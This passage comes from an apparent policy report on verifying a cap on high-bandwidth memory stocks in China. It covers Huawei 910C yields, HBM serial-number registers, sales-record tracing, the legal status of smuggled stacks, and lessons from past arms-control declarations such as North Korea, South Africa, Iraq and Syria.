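| In Huawei's failed packages | 2.08 | 16% |
| With other firms, loose, mounted or lost | 2.60 | 20% |

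The working chips would be about 300,000 910Bs and 890,000 910Cs. The 910Cs alone would fill about 2,300 CloudMatrix 384 systems. A baseline made today would then mainly list AI chips in data centres rather than trays of HBM stacks in warehouses.

Few loose stacks would remain in Huawei's share of the old stock, so declaring every stack and counting only mounted ones would give nearly the same total for that share. China would also have less to lose by agreeing to a full declaration. Under a supply cap, a closed list of exempt stacks would consist mostly of stacks already mounted in finished chips. The longer the negotiations take, the fewer loose stacks will remain, as long as 910C production continues.

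It also moves the main uncertainty from the warehouse to the scrap heap. Suppose Huawei's true packaging yield in 2024 and 2025 was 80 percent, but it told inspectors that the yield had been 70. For the shipments in the balance above, it could explain away 1.4 million stacks that it still had:

11.23 million − 9.83 million = 1.40 million

At the true yield, these would make about 140,000 working 910Cs. A rule that keeps failed packages on the list until inspectors see them destroyed would prevent this for future production, but not for packages that Huawei threw away in 2025.

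Inspectors could ask for the packaging plants' test records, or compare the number of finished chips with the number of interposers the plants bought, since every assembled package uses an interposer whether or not the package works. The 910C's yield probably changed as the plants gained experience, so inspectors would need monthly figures rather than a single two-year average.

If dozens of companies bought the 2.6 million stacks outside Huawei, China's government may not know where they all are. Its declaration could be honest but incomplete because a satellite manufacturer had forgotten a cabinet of HBM2E, or because a bankrupt start-up's creditors had sold its stock. Some stacks may also be mounted in equipment other than AI chips, so a count of AI chips would miss them.

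### The gap in the American plutonium account

Even a government that controls all its material and wants to count it correctly can end up with a gap. The US Department of Energy published a material balance for plutonium in 1996, in *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*. The United States had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes since 1944 and had 99.5 tonnes in September 1994.

The department could account for most of the difference. Nuclear tests and the bombing of Nagasaki had used up 3.4 tonnes, and another 3.4 tonnes had gone into waste. Reactors had consumed 1.2 tonnes by fission and other nuclear reactions. Radioactive decay, transfers to other countries and a few smaller items came to another 1.2 tonnes. According to the records, about 102.2 tonnes should therefore have remained:

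111.4 − 3.4 − 3.4 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 102.2

This was about 2.8 tonnes more than the department had, allowing for rounding. The department called the gap an "inventory difference", a term that replaced the more alarming "material unaccounted for". It attributed the gap to inaccurate early measurements, plutonium stuck in pipes and equipment, and errors in the records, rather than theft.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first nuclear weapon. The American gap was only 2.5 percent of all the plutonium the country had acquired, but by that measure it was enough for about 350 weapons. The same percentage of 13 million HBM stacks is about 327,000, enough for almost 41,000 910Cs.

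An HBM account should be easier to balance than a plutonium account in one respect, because stacks are separate objects that people can count. Plutonium passes through factories as liquids, powders and scrap, and operators have to measure it at each step. If inspectors had watched every stack since it left Samsung's factory, the gap could have been close to zero.

However, nobody kept an account of the old stock for this purpose. The stacks passed through traders and possibly shell companies, some of which had reason to keep poor records, and the packaging plants recorded their failures for commercial use. A Chinese declaration that balanced perfectly would be more suspicious than one with a gap of a few percent, because it would suggest that somebody had adjusted the losses to fit.

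The parties would have to agree beforehand on how large a gap in the account they would accept and what would happen if the gap were larger. A tolerance of 1 percent, like the one in the US licence exception, would allow 130,000 missing stacks, and China might be unable to meet it even if it hid nothing. A tolerance of 10 percent would be realistic for the old purchases, but it would allow 1.3 million missing stacks.

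The agreement should also allow corrections to the baseline. When the US government updated its plutonium account in 2012, the inventory difference fell from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes. If a Chinese company finds a forgotten lot of HBM2E three years after the baseline, it should be able to report the lot without putting its government in breach, as long as it does so before inspectors find it.

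## Whether a stack's maker, date and legal status can be established

Inspectors can usually find out who made an HBM stack, and probably the week it was made. They would need the seller's records to learn when it reached China, and even those may not show whether every later sale was legal.

### The teardowns of the Ascend 910C

The main physical evidence of Korean memory in Huawei's chips comes from TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its findings. On 25 August, it announced that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses, which it released only to subscribers (TechInsights, 2025). It disclosed its main results in October, and Bloomberg reported that it had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in "multiple samples" of the chip. TSMC made the logic dies, and the memory was HBM2E. According to Bloomberg's full story, the Samsung and SK Hynix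 parts came from two different samples.

To identify a stack's maker, analysts open the package and compare the size, markings and circuit layout of each die with those of parts whose maker they know. Samsung and SK Hynix lay out their memory differently, so a match is strong evidence of the maker even if the package label has been removed.

None of the companies that replied to Bloomberg disputed the identification. TSMC thought the logic dies were the same kind that TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and said it had since stopped making and shipping them. Samsung and SK Hynix only denied dealing with Huawei, and Huawei did not respond. Bloomberg said it was unclear when and how Huawei got the memory.

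A handful of samples can prove that Korean HBM2E went into some 910Cs, but not how much. If inspectors drew two chips at random and found Samsung memory in one and SK Hynix memory in the other, SK Hynix's share of all 910Cs could still be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Counting the sixteen stacks separately would not help much, because a packaging plant probably fills each chip from a single lot. A random sample of about 400 chips would give the share to within 5 percentage points. TechInsights used whatever chips it could get in 2025, so its samples were not random. They also cannot show what Huawei was packaging a year later.

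The SK Hynix memory found in the teardown fits SemiAnalysis's account, which includes other suppliers, better than AI Frontiers' claim that the whole stockpile came from Samsung. However, the SK Hynix stacks could also have come from an older purchase that neither count includes.

A teardown can sometimes expose a middleman as well. In 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a chip closely resembling Huawei's. Sophgo denied any direct business with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The die's design could be traced to the customer because a foundry makes a logic die for one client. Samsung sold HBM2E as a standard product to many companies, so its design cannot identify the buyer, and inspectors would need to match individual stacks to Samsung's sales.

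Independent teardowns have also become harder. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reported that China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List six days after the October story, barring the firm from doing business with organisations or individuals in China. A memory cap would therefore have to give inspectors an explicit right to take chips away and open them.

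### The identification register

Inspectors may not need to destroy many chips, because each stack has an electronic label. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), a standard from the industry body for memory, requires an 82-bit register that users can read but not change. These are the fields most relevant to a declaration:

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | 4 | Codes for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron |
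| Place of manufacture | 4 | A code that each maker chooses |
| Year | 8 | Years since 2011 |
| Week | 8 | Week of the year |
| Serial number | 34 | A number unique to the device |
| Stack height | 1 | Eight dies, or fewer |

A Samsung stack from the fortieth week of 2024 would have 13 in the year field and 40 in the week field. The 34-bit serial number field allows about 17 billion values, so Samsung would not have run out. The 2015 standard has no code for a Chinese maker, so CXMT and JHICC would need their own codes before inspectors could recognise their stacks this way.

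This edition of the standard predates HBM2E. But the register is accessed through a test port that every HBM generation up to HBM3 has had, according to the chip-design software company Cadence, so HBM2E stacks probably have a similar register.

Once a stack is in an AI chip, the logic die can read the register through this port. JEDEC allows this at any time, even while the memory is working, without disturbing the stored data. At the port's top speed, sending 82 bits takes less than two millionths of a second. Software could read all 3,072 stacks in a CloudMatrix 384 system almost instantly, if Huawei gave inspectors a way to run it.

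That condition is the main weakness. The register has no digital signature, a code that only the maker could have produced and that anyone could check. The inspector also reads the register through a logic die that Huawei designed and software that Huawei wrote, and relies on both to pass on a Samsung serial number unchanged.

Inspectors could reduce this dependence by opening a few of the chips and checking that the dies match the maker recorded in the register. They could also look for duplicates, since two stacks with the same maker and serial number cannot both be genuine, and ask Samsung whether it had issued the serial numbers. The standard allows makers to add their own test instructions and each of a stack's data channels to have its own identification, so Samsung may be able to recognise its stacks in ways that outsiders cannot.

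In a failed package, a dead logic die cannot read the stack's serial number. JEDEC requires a second set of test connections that runs directly from the stack to pins on the outside of the package, but each maker decides what these connections do. If Samsung's can return the serial number, inspectors could use them to identify the stacks in scrapped 910Cs and check how many packages really failed.

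Loose stacks are harder to read than mounted ones because they have no package pins, only thousands of metal contacts 25 micrometres across. Reading the register would require specialised test equipment and probably the maker's help, so inspectors in a warehouse might have to rely on visible marks instead. Micron marks its ordinary memory parts with a printed year and week and a laser-inscribed unique number. Similar marks on HBM would be useful, but they would be easier to alter than a register inside the stack.

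This slightly strengthens the case for counting only mounted memory, because a full declaration would also have to identify loose stacks, which are the hardest to identify electronically.

### Why the manufacturing date is not enough

A manufacturing date sets only the earliest possible delivery date. A stack whose register gives a manufacturing date in February 2025 cannot have reached China before the December 2024 deadline. But a stack made in October 2024 could have arrived that November, or spent a year in a warehouse outside China first.

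The overlap is probably large, because any stacks Samsung still had on 31 December would have had the same manufacturing dates as those it had just shipped. If some of the leftover stacks entered China in 2025, their registers would look just like those of pre-control stacks.

The week is also inexact, because making a stack takes months and JEDEC's description of the field does not specify whether the week refers to the memory dies, the stacking or the final test. Inspectors would have to ask each maker which step it uses.

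The manufacturing date would be more useful under a supply cap with a future start date. A stack dated 2028 could not belong to a stockpile that the parties exempted in 2027. Checking dates would catch newly made HBM2E from JHICC if the registers in those stacks were accurate, but it would miss old Korean stacks that entered China after the agreement began.

### Matching serial numbers with sales records

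Inspectors would have to trace a stack through several companies' records to establish its delivery date. Nobody has published such records for the old HBM2E, so the table describes what they would normally contain.

| Record | Holder | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping ledger | Samsung or SK Hynix | First buyer and date for each lot | Later resales |
| Export declaration | South Korean customs | Date, destination, value | Serial numbers |
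| Sales accounts | Distributor | Next buyer and date | Sales off the books |
| Import declaration | Chinese customs | Date of arrival | The final owner |
| Receiving log | Packaging plant | Date of use | The route the stack took |

In an invented case, an inspector reads a stack's serial number in a 910C, and Samsung's ledger lists the stack in a lot of 5,000 shipped to a Hong Kong distributor on 12 November 2024. The distributor's accounts show a sale to a Shenzhen trading company on 2 December, and Chinese customs recorded the lot's arrival on 9 December. The stack is pre-control if the cut-off is 31 December, but not if it is 2 December. These records don't show when Huawei got the stack, or whether the distributor knew that Huawei would get it.

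The last gap is the hardest to close, because the company that places an order may be acting for another. According to TrendForce's summary, CSIS warned in 2025 that companies permitted to order from TSMC might do so on Huawei's behalf, and that Huawei could obtain Samsung's products in the same way. Patel and colleagues believe something like this happened with HBM. If so, Huawei might not appear in Samsung's own ledger.

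Shipment totals would be easier to obtain than the history of each stack. Samsung could disclose how many HBM2E stacks it shipped to China each month without naming customers, and negotiators would then know its total and how many it shipped in December 2024. South Korean customs could compare the monthly figures with the value of declared exports, although its categories may be too broad to separate HBM from other memory. SK Hynix would have to provide the same figures for its own sales.

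Tracing individual stacks would require Samsung to disclose more. It could provide a list of each stack's serial number, first buyer and shipping date, but that would reveal its customers and might soon reveal its prices too. Hashing the serial numbers would not hide them, because a computer could try all 17 billion possibilities.

In a less revealing method, inspectors would send Samsung the serial numbers they had read and receive only a shipping date and country for each. China might worry that Samsung would pass the numbers to Washington, since the numbers would show which stacks had reached Huawei. South Korea's government could run the lookup service instead, with staff from both parties watching.

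Either company has good reason to refuse, because records that prove a stack's history could also prove that a distributor broke the law or that a salesperson ignored signs that the buyer was acting for Huawei. South Korea would probably have to authorise the disclosure and might want a promise that Washington would not use the records to punish Korean firms. Patel and colleagues consider Korean cooperation essential to enforcing the memory controls, and it would be just as important for a baseline.

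The records may also be incomplete. A trading company that existed for six months in 2024 may have kept poor accounts or none. The parties would need a rule for stacks with no documented history. They could treat such a stack as pre-control unless the evidence showed otherwise, which would favour its owner. Or they could treat it as new supply unless the owner could prove its age, which would count much of an honest owner's stockpile as a violation.

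### Three legal classes

A delivery before the deadline was not necessarily lawful. The United States added Huawei to its Entity List, which restricts exports to particular companies, in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to more foreign-made chips. Old Korean stacks in China can therefore fall into three classes under US law:

| How the owner got the stack | Likely status under US law | Evidence needed |
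|---|---|---|
| Bought before the deadline by a company under no restriction, and kept or used there | Lawful | Delivery date and buyer |
| Passed to Huawei despite the restrictions on it | Probably a violation by somebody in the chain | Every transfer, and what each seller knew |
| Brought into China after the deadline | Usually a violation, unless a licence or exception applied | Delivery date and any licence |

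The second class may be by far the largest. If Huawei received 80 percent of the old stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, and the restrictions on Huawei applied to those transfers, about 10.4 million stacks were pre-control but not lawful.

The text of the December 2024 rule indicates that it covered HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues say it covered only more advanced memory. If they were right, the third class would be smaller, because an HBM2E delivery in 2025 would have been legal for a buyer under no other restriction.

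Patel and colleagues (2025) and The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (November 2026) both reported that Korean HBM continued to reach China illegally after the deadline. The Information found the full extent unclear, as Stan notes, and gave no shipment volumes.

Calling old Korean memory in China "pre-control" is therefore a claim about when it was delivered. Inspectors cannot assume the claim is true, because the owner of a smuggled stack has a reason to make it. The claim is easiest to disprove for newer generations. A stack from 2026 is too recent to qualify, but HBM2E from 2024 could belong to any of the three classes.

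A stack that its owner bought lawfully in 2023 may now be inside a finished chip that American companies are barred from dealing in. In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* warned that advanced Chinese AI chips, including some Ascend models, had "likely" been developed or produced in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing in an item when they know that a violation has occurred. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the guidance amounts to a ban on using, selling, transferring, financing or servicing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, even for people outside the United States.

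China rejects this classification. Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025) reported that China called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and an abuse of export controls. Selling export-controlled AI chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). To fill in an "unlawfully obtained" column on a declaration form, China would have to accept an American law that it disputes, so it would probably leave the column blank.

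### Whether a baseline should admit unlawfully obtained stacks

The case for admitting stacks from the two unlawful classes is mainly practical. A smuggled stack holds as much data as a lawful one, so a baseline that omits it understates what the party has. If the United States refused to admit either class, it might exclude most of the stockpile that the baseline was supposed to cover.

Smuggled AI chips would be missing too, and these may contain a great deal of memory. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. If each held only 80 GB, as an H100 does, the central estimate would come to 37 million GB:

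466,000 × 80 GB = 37.3 million GB

This is equivalent to 2.3 million of the stacks used in the Ascend 910C. The true figure could be higher, because about half of the chips in 2025 were newer models with more memory.

Owners are also unlikely to declare stacks that they expect to lose. Let V be the value of some smuggled stacks to their owner, q the chance that inspectors find them if the owner hides them, and F the fine on top of losing them. If declaring the stacks means surrendering them, the owner gets nothing by being honest. Hiding them is worth, on average,

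(1 − q)V − qF

and this is positive whenever q is less than V ÷ (V + F). Epoch AI's central guess is that journalists and authorities detect about 25 percent of AI chip smuggling. At that rate the fine would have to exceed three times the value of the stacks to make surrender worthwhile, and at 10 percent it would have to exceed nine times. Loose stacks in a warehouse may be even harder to find, and China would first have to pass a law that punished owners for hiding them.

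Under an amnesty, an owner who declares its stacks keeps their full value, V, which is always better than hiding them. The parties could charge a fee for declaring. With a detection rate of 25 percent and a fine equal to V, hiding is worth half of V, so owners would still gain by declaring if the fee were less than that.

Defenders of the export controls have good reason to object to an amnesty. It would reward people who broke the rules and give nothing to companies that turned down Chinese orders. It could also encourage more smuggling, since traders who expected one would have reason to bring in as much HBM as possible beforehand. The rush before the 2024 deadline shows how quickly the market can respond. South Korean officials might also see little point in investigating shipments that Washington was about to forgive.

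Beijing might treat an amnesty as a partial repeal. It asked American officials to loosen the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. If the United States accepted every stack that had already arrived, China would get some of the relief it sought without a change in the rules.

Whether an amnesty for smuggled stacks would raise China's allowance depends on the type of cap. If the cap is a percentage of the declared baseline, each smuggled stack that China declares increases the amount it may keep, and the United States would have good reason to object. If the cap is a fixed amount, declared smuggled stacks count toward it and China's allowance stays the same. Excluding them would let China hold that memory on top of the cap.

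The parties could also count a stack without accepting that its owner got it lawfully, much as the CFE states set aside their legal dispute over Soviet weapons in 1991. An HBM agreement could state that listing a stack does not change its legal status in any country. Even if the United States promised not to use declarations as evidence, it could still prosecute a smuggler with evidence from other sources.

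To avoid encouraging another rush, the amnesty could cover only memory that reached China before a cutoff date set earlier than the first public news of the talks. Owners would have to declare later arrivals too, and put them in sealed storage. This would require proof of delivery dates, but only for stacks made recently enough that they might have arrived after the cutoff. For HBM2E from 2024, the parties would do better to count every stack without asking how it arrived, because tracing its legal history would often lead to a trading company that no longer exists.

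The United States would still have to change its own rules before the baseline inspections. Crowell & Moring note that no existing licence exception applies to chips under General Prohibition 10, and that dealing in them requires a separate waiver. The waiver would have to cover inspectors who wanted to run software on a 910C or remove one for a teardown, and any company that shipped the chips for them.

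## Whether undeclared stacks could be found later

An HBM stack in storage draws no power, gives off no heat and has no network connection, so the usual ways of locating AI hardware don't work on it. It is also very small. Assuming a footprint of 110 square millimetres, 400,000 stacks laid edge to edge would cover 44 square metres. If their trays took up four times that area and workers piled them 50 high, the whole stock would need less than 4 square metres of floor:

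400,000 × 110 mm² × 4 ÷ 50 = 3.5 m²

A storeroom could therefore hold enough memory for 50,000 Ascend 910Cs, if no packages failed.

Remote checks of a chip's location would not help either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which an AI chip answers messages from servers at known places, and the delay in each reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The paper notes that the method starts to work only when the chip is running in a data centre, and gives limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. A loose stack could not answer the messages at all, because it has no processor.

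### Hidden data centres and hidden memory

Researchers know more about the limits of searching for hidden data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and asked how small a data centre could be before a search would probably miss it. They measured size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is usually detectable, mainly by satellite, if nobody tries to conceal it. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

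Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. A program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners can also disguise a building. Allowing for disguise, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

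Ownership records cover more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

They also argue that if an agreement tracks all new chips, inspectors need to look for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins, because no chips can escape monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for finished chips but less so for loose memory. Inspectors at memory factories would never see a stack that left Samsung's factory in 2024, and somebody could build it into a new chip in 2029.

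The argument still works if inspectors follow every logic die from the foundry to a finished chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, because nobody can turn a hidden stack into an AI chip without a logic die. But companies can stockpile logic dies too, as Huawei did with dies from TSMC. Inspectors would have to find any hidden dies at the start, then monitor every foundry and packaging plant that could supply a secret chip. A further difficulty is that the memory cap limits stacks as well as chips, so a hidden stack would remain a breach for as long as it existed, even if nobody used it.

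### Accounts and packaging plants

A material balance can reveal that memory is missing even when nobody knows where to look. It is imprecise for the old purchases, because uncertain packaging yields and poor records could conceal more than a million stacks. It would work much better on stacks that inspectors had already counted. If a party declared 400,000 loose stacks, later reported using 200,000 and had 150,000 left, it would have to explain the other 50,000. But the balance would not reveal stacks that were never recorded, unless an outside figure, such as Samsung's sales, gave a different total.

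Accounting for other chip parts could also expose hidden memory. To turn 80,000 hidden stacks into 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, a party would need 20,000 logic dies that were not in its declared chips. It could get them by reporting good dies as rejects. At a foundry that made a million dies, overstating the reject rate by 2 percentage points would be enough. Inspectors would therefore have to check rejected dies as well as rejected HBM.

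At a declared packaging plant, inspectors would compare the serial numbers in each delivery with the baseline list and notice any that were missing from it, so a party with hidden stacks would have good reason to send them elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would need. A packaging plant would probably be easier to hide, since it could start with finished dies and memory. It would still need clean rooms, bonding machines and trained staff, and the machine makers' sales records might be the best way to find it.

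### Random checks of serial numbers

Inspectors could also pick stacks at random from finished chips and look up their serial numbers in the declared list. If 1 percent of the stacks in those chips came from hidden stock, 300 independent checks would find at least one hidden stack about 95 percent of the time.

The chance of finding a hidden stack depends on the share of stacks that are hidden and hardly at all on the total number. If China had 890,000 working 910Cs, they would contain about 7.1 million stacks, and 1 percent of those would be 71,000. If only 0.1 percent were hidden, or about 7,100 stacks, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95 percent.

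The checks also have to be independent. A packaging plant probably fills each chip from a single lot, so the eight stacks in a 910C are likely to be all listed or all unlisted. Reading every stack in 38 chips gives 304 serial numbers but only about 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding hidden stock falls to 32 percent. Inspectors should instead read one stack in each of 300 chips drawn from all the declared data centres.

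Forged serial numbers would be a more serious problem. Inspectors would read the numbers through a chip that the party designed, so the party could make a hidden stack report the serial number of a listed one. If 71,000 hidden stacks in the 910Cs had the same numbers as other stacks there, the chance that 300 checks would include two stacks with the same number would be about one in 8,000. To find duplicates, inspectors would have to run software on every chip. Even this would fail if the party used numbers from stacks that nobody could read because their packages had failed.

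Avellar and Grunewald cite a smuggling case that involved similar alleged forgery, a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and set up non-working replicas for inspectors, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors of loose HBM would face the same risk if they relied on printed labels.

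Random checks can find only stacks that inspectors have a chance of choosing. If a party keeps 500,000 hidden stacks in a storeroom and uses none, even a million checks would not find one. Checks would also miss unlisted stacks in chips at a data centre that inspectors never visit. After 300 checks without an unlisted stack, inspectors could be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the memory in the inspected chips was unlisted, but they would have learned nothing about the size of any hidden store.

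Avellar and Grunewald suggest another random test for AI chips, in which an inspector names a serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send in that chip. The parties could use this test for loose stacks too. It would catch a party that had secretly used declared stacks, because the party could not produce them on request, but it would not catch the use of undeclared stacks, since inspectors would not know their serial numbers.

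### Searches, informants and intelligence

Only a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place that is not on the declared list, could find loose stacks in an undeclared storeroom, and inspectors would need some idea of where to go. If there were 10,000 plausible buildings and the agreement allowed 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors choosing at random would have a 0.2 percent chance each year of visiting the right one. The owner could also move the stacks during the notice period, because sixteen hours is plenty of time to move a few trolleys of memory, though it would have been little time to hide a regiment's missiles.

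As Baker explains, national intelligence agencies can give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tips about undeclared nuclear sites, which the IAEA then investigates. Such investigations happen much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that makes these visits politically easier. An HBM agreement would need a similar right of access from the start, because a party hiding stacks would be unlikely to grant one later.

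Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among six possible layers of verification for AI agreements. All three need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well each would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Intelligence is hard for outsiders to check, and the accused party can dismiss it as fabricated.

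Hidden loose memory is much more likely to be reported once the party starts to use it, because packaging it involves more people. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden stock has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is about 10 percent. If the party opens a secret packaging plant and 200 people know, the chance rises to 87 percent. Even with ten people, the chance over ten years is 63 percent. Offering a reward and safe passage abroad could increase these chances, although colleagues who have all profited from the scheme may be less likely to report it than the 1 percent figure implies.

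### North Korea's plutonium

Five declarations of weapons or nuclear material show how these methods have worked. North Korea's was the only one that inspectors quickly proved wrong from physical evidence.

In May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so the amount of americium indicates how long ago the plutonium was purified. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium left in the waste also had a different composition from the declared product, although both should have come from the same fuel.

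Inspectors had noticed inconsistencies by July, two months after North Korea's declaration, but they could not tell how much plutonium was missing. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the additional plutonium might have amounted to "grams or kilograms". Albright thought North Korea could have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* gives a worst case of 8 to 9 kilograms from the main reactor, and some American agencies believed a smaller reactor had provided up to 2 kilograms more.

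Satellite photographs pointed inspectors to two sites. One building near the separation plant had two storeys in early pictures and one in later ones, because workers had piled earth around the lower floor. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992, before they received this information, and had seen no sign of a basement. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused. It called the sites military and objected that the request relied on information from another country. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance. In late 1994, inspectors still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had.

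### Stocks exposed by records, defectors or new governments

In the other four cases, physical evidence was absent, inconclusive or not enough to locate what was missing.

**SS-23 missiles.** The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23s when the INF Treaty took effect in 1988. It had transferred another 72 to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, 24 to each, two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). Those 72 were almost a quarter of the combined 311. The American baseline inspections could not have found them, because inspectors went to listed Soviet sites and these missiles belonged to other countries' armies.

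The United States did not learn of the transfer until 1990. An Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990) reported that American officials asked Moscow about the missiles after an East German news report mentioned them. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whose communist governments had just fallen, confirmed that they had received Soviet missiles. The number of missiles remained unclear for some time. The same story reported 72 in Czechoslovakia alone, while *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990) mentioned estimates for the whole region that ranged from fewer than 50 to 100.

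Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman and a critic of the treaty's verification, argued that Washington would have been "totally in the dark" without the political changes in Eastern Europe. He noted that the Pentagon had published an estimate of only "over 75" SS-23s in 1988, so it had no good independent figure to compare with the Soviet declaration. A party to a memory cap could likewise give loose stacks to companies in a third country before the baseline date. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require each party to declare recent transfers abroad as well as the stacks it still held.

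**South Africa.** The government built six nuclear devices and the core of a seventh, then dismantled them before inspectors arrived. By 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect, it had removed and melted down all the highly enriched uranium. It declared the uranium in its new form and had no obligation to disclose the former weapons.

Inspectors then audited records going back to the 1970s. They found apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 accounts of both enrichment plants but thought poor measurements could explain them. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (September 1992) concluded that there was "no evidence" of an incomplete inventory. Inspectors had also visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had dug two test shafts there in 1976 and 1977 and then abandoned the site. A large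 stock of weapons-grade uranium metal made inspectors suspect a former weapons programme, but the disclosure came from President F. W. de Klerk in March 1993.

After the announcement, inspectors used thousands of old operating records to explain much of the discrepancy at the plant that had made the weapons-grade uranium. By September 1993 they had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). They were lucky the records still existed, because safeguards agreements required states to keep them for only five years. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because its managers regarded it as ordinary metal. South Africa also withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

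Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure to detect it partly to the agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of known facilities. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons and sent new inspectors with much broader powers. Even so, Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons.

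UN inspectors used trade records to expose Iraq's denial that it had produced biological agents. They learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over more than half a million pages of documents that it said he had hidden on a farm.

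Iraq later showed the risk of treating every gap in the accounts as a hidden stock. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. Some of its accounts still did not balance when the United States invaded in 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. An honest HBM owner who threw away failed packages without keeping records could also struggle to prove that they were not hidden.

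Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon doubted that the declaration was complete. They raised 26 issues with it, some because samples from declared sites contained unexpected chemicals, and had resolved only seven when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The samples made the inspectors suspicious but did not lead them to the missing weapons.

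An OPCW team found undeclared munitions, related materials and extensive documentation in Syria in May 2026, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). The munitions included rockets of the same type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) credits the find to both the OPCW and Syria's interim authorities. By September, the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

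The new government had also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme by mid-October, the Syrian state news agency reported in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). The same agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that the OPCW's director-general commended Syria's cooperation on 24 November. Even with a cooperative government, inspectors took 17 months after Assad's fall to find the munitions.

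| Case | What was missing or undisclosed | What exposed it | Time from declaration to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
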